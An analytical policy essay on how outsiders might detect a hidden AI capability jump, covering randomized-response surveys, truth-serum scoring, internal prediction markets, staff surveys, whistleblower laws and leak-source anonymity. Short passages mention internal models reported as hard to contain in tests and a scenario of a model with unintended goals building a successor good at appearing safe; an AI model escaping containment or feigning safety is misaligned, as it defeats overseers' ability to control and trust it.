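This method works well for measuring something common. If 400 of a company's 2,000 staff use a secret model in their work, about 700 people will say yes, and the formula gives an estimate of 20% using it. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 2 percentage points.

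If only five of the 2,000 know, the organiser should expect 502.5 yes answers, compared with 500 if nobody knew. But the coins alone typically move the count by 19 in either direction. Warner's formula for the standard error can be written as

√( [π(1 − π) + p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)²] / n )

where π is the true share, *n* is the number of respondents and *p* is the chance that an answer is true, which is 0.75 with the coins. The first term is ordinary sampling error and the second is the noise that the coins add. With five knowers the second term is about 300 times as large as the first, and the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. The true share is 0.25%, so the signal vanishes. About 78 people would have to know before the expected result stood two standard errors above zero. To detect a share of 0.25% that clearly, the organiser would need about 480,000 respondents.

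Reducing the noise would remove most of the insiders' protection before it gave outsiders reliable information. With the coins, someone who knows is three times as likely to say yes as someone who doesn't, so an employer who saw one person's yes would raise its estimate of the chance that they knew from 0.25% to only 0.75%. If the organiser instead made 99% of answers true, about 25 people would say yes, compared with 20 if nobody knew. The five extra answers could still easily be chance, but an employer who obtained the answers would have a list of about 25 people, about five of whom knew.

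Repeating the survey has the same drawback. Over twelve rounds of the coin-flip survey, an employee who knew of a capability jump would answer yes about nine times, and one who didn't would answer yes about three times, so anyone who could link each person's answers could identify the insiders.

Warner had more common traits in mind. In one of his examples, 60% of people have the trait, and a tenth of them would lie in an ordinary survey of 1,000 people. If answers are true 70% of the time, randomizing cuts the mean squared error by 60%. This result assumes that everyone follows the instructions once they feel protected, which Warner left for others to test. If only five people know a secret, a few colleagues who misunderstand the coin procedure could affect the result as much as those five do.

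### Rewarding the few who know

Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Respondents earn a separate score for predicting accurately.

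Suppose 10% of respondents answer yes to a question about a secret jump, but respondents predicted on average that 4% would. A yes scores ln(10/4), or about 0.92, and a no scores ln(90/96), or about −0.06. People who know of the jump have reason to expect more yes answers than their colleagues predict, so they can expect to gain by answering yes. In theory, honest answers have the highest expected score as long as other respondents are honest too.

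Scores matter only if the organiser pays people for them. When the answer is secret, whoever makes the payments can identify the people who said yes, because they earned the most. An outside body could handle the money and keep the records from the employer, but staff would have to trust it not to leak them, because they could lose their jobs.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same comparison to choose an answer. Its "surprisingly popular" rule picks whichever answer gets more votes than respondents predicted. In the example above, it picks yes, although 90% of respondents said no.

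They explain the rule with a question about whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say "yes" and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say "no" and expect to be outnumbered. As a result, "no" turns out to be more popular than people predicted.

A similar argument can produce the figures in the AI example. Suppose 10% of respondents would say yes if there were a jump, and 1% would say yes even if there weren't, as a joke or by mistake. Respondents know these two rates but not whether there is a jump. If on average they put the chance of a jump at one third, their average prediction for the share of yes answers is 10/3 + 2/3, or 4%. A result of 10% is above that prediction and points to a jump, while 1% is below it and points to none.

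Unlike a prediction market, this method doesn't require anyone to establish the truth later, so an organiser could use it to ask about a capability the company never plans to announce.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions with checkable answers, on topics including state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. For the artworks, it lowered the share of votes needed to judge a piece expensive from 50% to about 25%. Five people in a company of 2,000 make up 0.25% of the staff, about a hundredth of that lower threshold.

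With so few insiders, small errors in the predictions decide the result. If all five answer honestly and nobody else says yes, the actual share of yes answers is 0.25%. Staff who expect very few yes answers might still predict 1% because it is a round number. Yes would then be less popular than predicted, and the rule would wrongly conclude that there was no jump. Prelec and colleagues also expect some people to find the prediction too hard and answer 50%. If 20 of the 2,000 did so, they would add half a percentage point to the average prediction, twice the share of people who know.

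Staff outside the project would also have to know roughly how many colleagues would be aware of a jump if one had happened, and companies try to conceal that number. People who want to protect the company can distort the result without lying about what they know. In the 10% example, if a tenth of respondents predicted 70% instead of 4%, the average prediction would rise to 10.6% and the rule would switch to no.

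The organiser could instead survey only the 50 people closest to training the model. Five insiders would then make up 10% of respondents, as in the example. But an outsider would have to identify those 50 people, and each respondent would be hidden among 50 people rather than 2,000.

### Markets that companies run for their own staff

Some companies have run prediction markets for employees. These markets can settle questions that public ones can't, such as whether the best unreleased model will pass a certain test by June, because the company can check the result itself. Staff who trade with their employer's approval also don't risk their jobs by betting.

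*Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott, 2002) describes one of the earliest trials of internal markets, which covered twelve forecasts at the computer maker Hewlett-Packard between 1996 and 1999, nearly all of product sales. Each market had between 7 and 26 active traders and ran for a week, at lunchtime and outside working hours. The organisers chose most of the traders from marketing and finance because they expected staff there to know different things. They added about five people from the company's laboratories who knew little about sales, to make trading easier.

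In the eight cases with an official forecast, the markets were closer to actual sales six times and correctly indicated whether sales would be above or below the forecast every time. But the improvement was often small. In one case the official forecast was 1,838 units and the market predicted about 1,794, but the company sold only 1,152. Chen and Plott write that "if the participants know nothing, the mechanism will produce nothing." A market at an AI company would likewise need traders who had seen the model or its test scores.

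*A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* reports a similarly modest gain at Intel, where an internal betting system was more accurate than the official sales forecast 59% of the time.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), the largest of these studies, found that markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous maker of basic materials all improved on expert forecasts, reducing mean squared error by as much as 25%. An earlier draft (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) names the third firm as Koch Industries and reports that Google's markets had 1,465 traders between 2005 and 2007, while Koch's had 57, whom a manager had picked for their expertise. Koch's markets showed almost no bias, but Google's were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. Google's bias faded as traders gained experience.

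In Google's internal markets, project members and their friends made about 10% of the trades. They were more optimistic than other traders, and their trades were not reliably profitable. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they may have been overconfident or trying to impress management. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters did better, since they had relevant knowledge and less reason to make a particular project look good. At an AI company, the team that built a model might similarly overrate it, while experienced colleagues who could correct the price might not have access to the model.

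Google's internal markets covered more than 60% of its company-wide quarterly goals, but excluded projects it considered too confidential for all staff to bet on and the goals that mattered most to its share price. An AI company would have the same reason to exclude a secret capability jump, because a change in the price could alert 2,000 employees to something only five knew. It could let only those five trade, but they would learn little from one another, and outsiders would see nothing unless the company published the price.

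Managers sometimes acted on the prices. Traders at Google bet heavily that the company would fail to hire a senior executive for a new project, a goal it had missed for six quarters. A manager then announced changes to the plan, and Google met the goal that quarter. Ford decided against a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner partly because of its internal market. Hewlett-Packard staff seem to have used the markets more than once when preparing official forecasts, although the evidence is anecdotal.

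Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management shut down or restricted a market after it had forecast trouble with a project, and one of the projects became a well-known failure. The managers may have disliked being measured, or they may have already known about the trouble and not wanted the rest of the staff to find out. A price that reveals a serious problem can also create inside information, which may force a company to restrict share trading by its staff or tell investors early. If a law gave regulators access to an AI company's internal prices, managers would have one more reason not to run a market.

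### What recent surveys ask

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI tools helped them. About 37% were academics or doctoral students, and the rest included engineers, researchers, founders and METR's own staff. The median respondent said AI had tripled the speed of their work. METR considers the value of the work more informative, because AI can make people very fast at tasks that hardly matter. The median respondent said AI had multiplied that value by 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. On one version of the question, respondents put the figure at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027.

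Anthropic has asked its own staff similar questions. METR notes that the surveys in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, while the Mythos system card reported a Slack poll of 130 people. The poll came out with the rest of the Mythos results, so it gave outsiders no advance warning.

A monthly version of such a survey might catch a jump without anyone having to reveal it. Staff would report only how much AI helped them, and outsiders would answer the same question for comparison. Suppose 130 employees answer each month, and their answers typically differ from the average by about 1. Chance would move the average by about 0.12 from one month to the next. If a new internal model raised the average from 2 to 2.5, the change would stand out, particularly since METR's respondents reported a rise of only about 0.06 a month over the previous year.

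A staff survey might have detected Mythos, which staff used for six weeks before Anthropic published its results, or Model 2, which staff relied on for coding. It would miss a model that only five of 2,000 staff could use, because even if those five people's answers rose from 2 to 10, the company's average would rise by only 0.02.

Respondents may also misjudge how much AI helps them. An earlier METR study found that developers overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. In the 2026 survey, METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Constant exaggeration would cancel out in a comparison between months, but exaggeration caused by excitement about a new model would not. Anthropic's staff did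 overrate Mythos at first.

A gap between two groups can also have causes other than secret knowledge. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their estimates because they knew about its earlier findings. AI company staff might report unusually large gains for ordinary reasons too, such as more practice with the tools. A change in the gap would therefore be a better signal than its size.

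METR also asked respondents for the most impressive AI capabilities they had seen. Inside an AI company, a truthful answer could directly reveal a jump. It would also be the riskiest answer to give, because the details might show which project the respondent worked on.

Other recent surveys are less suited to the task:

- Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) put its questions to companies instead of individual staff. One asks which safeguards a company requires when it uses its best models internally, such as keeping logs for at least 30 days. The answers could show how carefully a company treats a secret model but not whether it has one.
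- Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report forecasts for 2035. Someone who knew of a jump this month would have little reason to give a very different answer about a date so far off.
- The informal poll that Buck and Anders mention concerns the insiders' usual advantage. It would have to become a regular survey to show when that advantage had suddenly grown.

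A forecasting panel could ask staff and outsiders about events that will soon become public, such as whether any released model will reach a certain test score within six months. Suppose each group has 100 people, whose forecasts typically differ from their group's average by 15 percentage points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of about 2 points between the two averages. If 20 of the staff knew of a jump and raised their forecasts from 10% to 70%, the staff average would rise by 12 points, which would be easy to see. If only one person knew, it would rise by 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Like a release contract, the questions would also miss a model that the company meant to keep internal.

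### Who answers, and how candidly

An outside organisation can email staff without their employer's help, but few may reply. METR got answers from about 2% of the people it emailed, although the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. It paid about 70% of all participants, $200 on average. At a 2% response rate, emailing all 2,000 employees of a company would yield 40 answers. If five of those employees knew about a secret capability jump, the chance that at least one of them would reply is about 10%. It could be lower, since people with a secret have more reason to ignore the email.

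AI company staff sometimes speak up in large numbers. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted. They included 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. About 24% signed anonymously, even though Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed it. Far more people would probably want anonymity if they were asked a question their bosses didn't want asked. The list also can't replace a survey, because it doesn't show how many people saw the statement and chose not to sign.

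People who do answer may be swayed by their stake in the company. When Google's share price rose 2%, prices in its internal markets were briefly 3 to 4 percentage points higher for outcomes that were good for the company. New employees were also more optimistic. A staff survey at an AI company whose valuation had just doubled might therefore show a burst of enthusiasm even if the company had no new model. Staff who own shares could gain from exaggerating a capability jump before a funding round, or from hiding one that might attract regulators.

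Colleagues influence one another. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that trades were strongly correlated among Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other. If ten people on one team report the same impression, they may all have got it from the same demonstration or from one excited colleague.

With the employer's consent, an organiser could survey all the staff and free them from confidentiality agreements for the survey. But the company might insist on approving the questions or seeing the results before publication, and could then remove anything that pointed to a secret model. It could give up some of this control by agreeing in advance to publish the answers to the same few questions every month. If it stopped after a year, outsiders would have reason to ask why, though the staff might just have grown tired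 of the survey, as many of METR's respondents did with a single one.

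## Anonymous and protected reporting by staff

If only five of a company's 2,000 employees know of a capability jump, a survey will almost certainly miss it, but any one of the five could report it. That employee can describe what the model does, which a market price can't show, and the journalist or official who receives the tip can ask for a document or call a second source.

False tips are easy to send because an anonymous sender loses nothing if a tip proves false. Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 5% chance that a company is hiding a capability jump. If it is, there is a 10% chance that somebody will send a tip this month. If it isn't, there is a 1% chance that a crank, a rival or a confused colleague will send one anyway. A tip then raises the journalist's estimate from 5% to about 34%. If genuine senders can supply a convincing document 60% of the time and false ones 3% of the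 time, a tip with such a document raises the estimate to about 91%.

### What staff have disclosed so far

The closest thing to a tip about a secret jump is the Q* letter. According to Reuters, several OpenAI researchers wrote to the company's board in November 2023 about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter and relied on two people familiar with it, and another outlet's source denied that the board had received one. But the story appeared about ten months before OpenAI released o1, a far longer warning than any known bet on an AI secret has provided.

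In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. This explained why former staff so rarely spoke up. Kokotajlo refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Tech Policy Press. Whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate, and OpenAI has since removed the policy, The Information reports. The right-to-warn letter followed in June. Without the ban on criticism, former staff could call OpenAI reckless, but they still couldn't reveal a secret test score without breaking their confidentiality agreements.

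Since then, most of the news has come from anonymous sources. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 16 cases related to AI safety between March 2025 and February 2026, out of 30 anonymous cases that AIWI selected. The number of insiders ranged from one to more than 30, and most of them went to the press. None of the 16 cases was about a hidden model far stronger than the public ones. In the nearest case, Meta engineers reported the opposite problem, telling reporters in 2025 that the company's largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, wasn't ready. AIWI's list is only a selection, so someone may have tried to report a jump in a case it left out.

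Insiders may know little about a model's capabilities at first. In another case on the list, eight people told the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Testers said they had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into an earlier six-month test, so even an honest tip in the first few weeks would have missed them.

Some people speak under their own names. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. A resignation like this shows that someone with access is worried, but it doesn't by itself reveal what any model can do.

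In November 2026, at least two dozen people came closer to revealing a capability jump when they spoke to Mills. They described rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research that had shocked researchers, and models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In these statements, neither company disputed that the internal models were far ahead.

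Mills had so many sources at and around two companies that she could report the gap without identifying any of them, but her article gives no test scores and doesn't say how large the gap is. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) covered the same claims later that day. Treating the two articles as independent confirmation would count the same sources twice.

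There is little data on tips from staff. *Call on AI Companies* points out that none of the major AI companies publishes data on how well its reporting channels work or what comes of the reports. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, California will publish anonymised annual summaries of the safety incidents that companies report, starting in 2027. However, these summaries won't include a model that has caused no incident.

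Older cases from other industries suggest that tips can be slow. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least two-thirds first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. The wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, so that was fast enough, but Anthropic announced Mythos six weeks after its staff first used it. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80% had done so by their last report. AIWI found a similar pattern in six cases involving named technology workers, who all tried internal channels first.

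Employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of Beri and Baker's cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers were anonymous, though Beri and Baker think the share is probably low because their cases came from lists of famous ones. Their sample also leaves out people whose reports had no effect and people who kept quiet.

### What each channel protects

The table shows the main channels as of December 2026 and whether a capability jump would qualify under each if the company had broken no law and caused no incident.

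| Channel | Who can use it | Would a jump alone qualify? | Who hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, report to officials | Staff who manage the gravest risks | No | State attorney general or a federal authority |
| SB 53, anonymous internal report | The same staff, and perhaps others | No | The company and its board |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody, as it has no whistleblower provisions | No | Nobody |
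| EU AI Office's tool | People with a professional link to the developer | Probably not | The AI Office |
| Proposed federal act | Current and former staff and contractors | Only if the company mishandled a serious danger | Regulators, Congress or managers |
| Independent advice bodies | AI company insiders | Yes | The adviser |
| The press | Anyone | Yes, but without legal protection | Potentially everyone |

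California's law matters most because so many AI staff work there. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the state's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a breach of any law, but not those who report a serious danger that breaks no law. SB 53 partly filled this gap in 2025. It protects "covered employees" (those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents) when they report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

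A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A model's ability to prove famous conjectures doesn't qualify. The staff who wrote the Q* letter would also have struggled to show a specific danger in a system that solved grade-school mathematics problems.

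LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that people may stay silent because they can't tell whether a new kind of risk is large enough to qualify. It is also unclear who is covered. A broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only part of the safety team. A California Legislature analysis lists the removal of protections for contractors among the bill's amendments, so outside testers who see a model early may not be covered.

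Any employee can also report a breach of SB 53 itself, which forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. If a company had a dangerous model and publicly denied it, staff could therefore safely report the denial to the authorities, but they could not use this route if the company said nothing.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the sender monthly and its board quarterly, but the law doesn't explicitly bar it from trying to identify the sender. An employee who acts in good faith can use the channel, but is protected from retaliation only if they also have reasonable cause for their belief. LawAI adds that the state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliating, although the employee can also sue.

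The public would learn little from any of this. California's SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect employees who go public, even when the danger is imminent, and it exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. An official could therefore learn of a capability jump months before the announcement without forecasters finding out.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* found no whistleblower provisions in it as of January 2026. New York's general law helps more, because it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. An engineer in a New York office might therefore have better protection than a colleague in San Francisco. The engineer would still need to show a danger, though, and a capability jump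 isn't always dangerous.

The EU's channel is better designed for anonymity. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* has a secure inbox where people can send documents and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, so officials can test a claim before acting on it. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and board members among its possible users.

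Reports must concern harmful practices or other violations of the AI Act, so they probably can't cover a strong model that a company has assessed properly but kept secret. EU protection against retaliation was due to cover reports of AI Act violations from 2 August 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. That protection may do little for an engineer fired in California.

The broadest protection, the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is still only a proposal. Introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, it would cover "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI, with no threshold of 50 casualties. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art model. An employee who thought a secret model was poorly guarded could report the lapse, and officials would learn that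 the model existed. Staff who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. The bill doesn't mention reports to the press.

Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that 22 groups have backed the bill, which a Senate committee on health, education and labour has to consider. AIWI (2026) wants a stronger version, but thinks this one would still improve insiders' position. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. That doesn't settle what happens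 to the amendment.

Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a separate bill to protect people who report wrongdoing at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees. But building a powerful model in secret isn't wrongdoing in itself. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against whistleblower provisions, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

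Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may have made the SEC a more relevant channel for staff reports. If the company misled investors about its models, an employee could report that to the SEC, which pays for useful tips. But companies can usually stay silent about products they haven't announced. Beri and Baker suggest rewarding AI whistleblowers with a share of the penalty, perhaps 10% to 30% as in US financial regulation. A tip about a lawful capability jump would earn nothing under this scheme, because there would be no penalty to share.

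Insiders can consult independent advice bodies even if no one has broken the law. AIWI offers them confidential and anonymous conversations with experts about anything that concerns them. This can help someone decide whether their worry is reasonable and which channel is safest, but the public learns nothing unless the person reports the concern elsewhere.

Companies can also promise staff protection in their own policies. OpenAI published its policy after the dispute over exit agreements. A revised version in January 2026 fully or partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, according to a press summary that AIWI reproduces.

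### The anonymity problem with five suspects

Suppose five people know of a capability jump and a newspaper prints an accurate, detailed account of it. Without other clues, the company would give each of them a 20% chance of being the source. If 500 people knew, the chance would be 0.2%.

There are usually other clues. If one of the five has complained about the secrecy and seems three times as likely to talk as each of the others, the probability that this person is the source rises to 3/7, or 43%, though they may be innocent. A clue that fits only half the suspects, such as a turn of phrase or knowledge of a particular test, halves their number. About nine such clues would narrow 500 people down to one, but two or three would be enough for five people.

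Companies can search for these clues automatically, so the details that help verify a tip also make its sender easier to find. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's Slack messages, emails and documents. The team gave it news articles based on leaks, and it compared them with internal messages to identify who had access to the leaked information.

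An engineer who would lose $3 million if dismissed, and has a 20% chance of dismissal, faces an expected loss of $600,000, with no winnings to offset it. A tip is less likely than a bet to lead to fraud charges, but the sender could still be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Most of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers went ahead anyway. At least 87% seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and money played a part for only 27%.

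Several people could report together. Three matching accounts are more credible than one, and a company may hesitate to fire three of the five people who best understand its strongest model. But if the company knows that three of the five took part, it can suspect each of them with 60% probability, compared with 20% if only one had reported. Someone also has to ask the others to join, and if each colleague has a 10% chance of telling management, asking two of them creates a 19% chance that management finds out before anyone has reported anything.

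An intermediary could avoid those conversations by keeping each report sealed until three people had sent matching ones. The cost is that most reports from small circles would stay sealed. Suppose each insider independently has a 10% chance of filing a report:

| Insiders | Chance that at least one reports | Chance that at least three report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 30 | 96% | 59% |

Staff can also lower their risk of being identified by waiting until more people know the secret. If that number grows from five to 200 in a month, each person is only 0.5% likely to be the source of a tip sent at the end of the month, provided that the tip leaves out everything only the first five knew. For a secret kept for six weeks, like Mythos, waiting a month would use up about 70% of the possible lead time.

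An intermediary could instead check the sender's documents and publish only a short finding, for example that at least one leading company has a model far ahead of any public one. Readers would have to trust the intermediary and wouldn't know which company the finding described. The company would know, and would still suspect its five insiders. Publishing on fixed dates and withholding technical details would give the company fewer clues about the sender.

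The intermediary would also have to withstand legal pressure. AIWI reports that in 2025 OpenAI sent more than seven nonprofits broad subpoenas for information about their funding and their communications about Elon Musk, and that one of them lost its insurance cover. An organisation that routinely destroyed documents after checking them would have little to hand over, but it couldn't defend its findings if the company denied them. Beri and Baker recommend that a future AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips through lawyers or an online platform. A lawyer can confirm that a client works at the company without naming them, though even this narrows the list of suspects.

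### What companies themselves must report

When the law requires a company to report, its staff don't have to take the risk of reporting themselves. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send California's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. An earlier version would have made these assessments public. The final law keeps the summaries confidential, according to the California Legislature analysis.

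A quarterly summary can easily miss a short-lived secret. A six-week secret that starts at a random time has about a 46% chance of spanning the end of a quarter. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model, which was secret for 11 days, the chance is about 12%. A secret that lasts seven months, as GPT-4's did, would span at least two quarterly summaries.

Even then, the summary might not mention the jump, because it covers catastrophic risk and not capability in general. A company could truthfully report that the risk was low without mentioning that its new model was far better at mathematics than any other. The office gets the company's conclusions without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent procedure for checking those conclusions.

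Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in laws on internal deployment, any of which could let a capability jump go unreported. One is unclear scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively", so five researchers using a new model for a month might not count. Neither law requires a public transparency report for a model that stays inside the company, because both tie those reports to external release.

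The rules are also written for a finished product, while an internal model can change every day. Developers decide which changes are large enough to require a new disclosure. A company could train a model further in January, connect it to new tools in February and let many copies work together in March, and judge each step too small to report, even though together they might amount to a large jump. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for updates when capabilities change materially, but the developer again decides what is material.

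The last gap is that regulators don't know what to ask about. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But they would first have to suspect there was something to examine, and the act's ban on deployment without evaluation applies only once a model leaves the company. New York will make large developers register, so officials will know who the developers are but not which models they have. In the EU, developers must report a model's capabilities in detail when they put it on the market. For a model that stays internal, officials mostly get a general description of the company's safety procedures. Kwon and Casper conclude that, under the proposed federal law, a company could run a highly capable internal system for years without detection unless it released the system or someone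 inside spoke up.

Incident reports are due sooner. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both laws shorten the limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of these deadlines applies if a model behaves well or nobody notices its misbehaviour.

A 2026 proposal would have developers disclose what their internal models can do, how they use them, which safeguards apply and who oversees them. Some of this information would go into public documents such as system cards, and some into private reports to regulators. Disclosures about what a model can do would directly cover a capability jump, even if the model was harmless. But a company that chose its own tests could still miss a jump or play it down.

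Making such disclosure a legal duty would also protect staff. California already protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the government. If hiding a large capability jump were illegal, any of the five employees who knew about it would be protected if they reported it, even if they couldn't show that it might kill 50 people. Contractors would still not be protected, and a company with only five suspects might still guess who had reported it.

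## Whether bringing the secret out early does good or harm

If a market, survey or tip revealed a hidden capability jump, regulators, rival companies, foreign spies and criminals could all learn about it at about the same time. Whether that does good or harm depends on which of them can act on the news first and how much detail it contains.

### Time to prepare

The main argument for early disclosure is that some decisions about a model become hard to reverse before the public hears of it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how this could happen. A company first uses a new model internally to build a more capable one. If the first model has goals that nobody intended, or serves only a handful of people, it may build a successor with the same fault. The successor might do visible damage only after its release, but by then the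 company may depend on it, and it may be good at appearing safe. Outsiders would have to intervene while the first model was still internal, so they would need to know it existed.

The post illustrates the argument with the group's scenario *AI 2027*, though the scenario isn't evidence for it. In the scenario, only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI progress accelerate. The models available to the public are months behind, which is partly why nobody acts effectively.

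The post's author tentatively argues that companies shouldn't delay a public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. A release lets people learn what AI can do by using it, gives safety researchers a better model to study, and spreads power more widely. The author thinks that giving a model to a few selected outsiders misses most of these benefits. Merely revealing a model through a leak or a price movement would achieve even less, because nobody outside the company could use it.

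Disclosing that a model exists also avoids some of the drawbacks of releasing it. The news gives rivals and criminals a reason to act, but it doesn't give them access to the model. The author thinks the biggest drawback of release is plausibly that it speeds up rivals' research, since competitors can use a released model in their own work or train cheaper models on its answers. The author also accepts that delaying the release of dangerous models probably reduces misuse in the short term.

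Anthropic's announcement of Mythos led governments, intelligence agencies and banks to ask for access so that they could fix their own software before attackers had similar tools, according to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*. They knew what to ask for because Anthropic had described the model's hacking ability. If a bank had seen only a rising market price on "a far stronger model", it would have had no particular reason to check its software. The warning was less useful to the people who maintain free software, many of whom were struggling with a flood of bug reports.

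### Rivals and spies

Even a vague rumour can prompt a rival to start work. OpenAI began its attempt on the Millennium problems partly because of an inaccurate rumour about two mathematicians' work. Its agents produced 300 billion tokens (fragments of text), which would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The mathematicians rushed to publish their own results. They bore most of the harm, while everyone else may have got a proof sooner.

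OpenAI could respond within days because it already had a strong enough model. A company without such a model couldn't match a capability jump that quickly, but it might cut its safety tests short or bring forward a larger training run. If it did, the leak would have given the public a few weeks' warning but made the next model more dangerous.

Details make a leak more harmful as well as more useful. Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, relays a report from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. Maintainers normally discuss a security fix for a few days, but this time somebody was probing a website for the flaw about ten minutes after they shared the fix. A leaked report that a secret model had broken a particular program could also prompt attackers to look for the flaw. They would learn much less from a market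 price on an unnamed model.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective argues that if speculators can spot insiders' bets and copy them in real time, armies and intelligence agencies can spot them too. Gillison (2026), in *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets*, reports that hours before the June 2025 strikes on Iran, an automated account and a large trader followed one suspicious bet with $200,000 and $100,000 respectively. David Szakonyi, a co-founder of the collective, said it would be "naive" to think that foreign intelligence agencies weren't watching. Gillison describes no case of a government acting on such a bet.

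If word of a military raid gets out a few hours early, people could die. The danger from a signal about an AI model is probably smaller, since foreign agencies already have good reason to spy on every leading AI company. But a spy agency can act on weaker evidence than a regulator can. If a flag raises the estimated chance of a hidden jump from 5% to 19%, that may be enough for the agency to move staff from one target to another, while a regulator may need stronger evidence before it can demand anything.

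### How companies would respond

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, objected to the Manifold market on the extinction statement. His organisation was still recruiting signatories and preparing for the press, and an early leak could have left it with nothing ready to give journalists. He accepted that the market helped people predict whether a statement was coming, but he thought a rushed statement would have left the public worse informed overall, as a rushed book would.

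His objection is strong in that case because the public was going to see the statement within days and could do little with the advance notice. It is weaker for a model that a company may hide for seven months or never announce. A company could still argue that it needs time to test a model before describing it. Early impressions of Mythos, for example, were too favourable.

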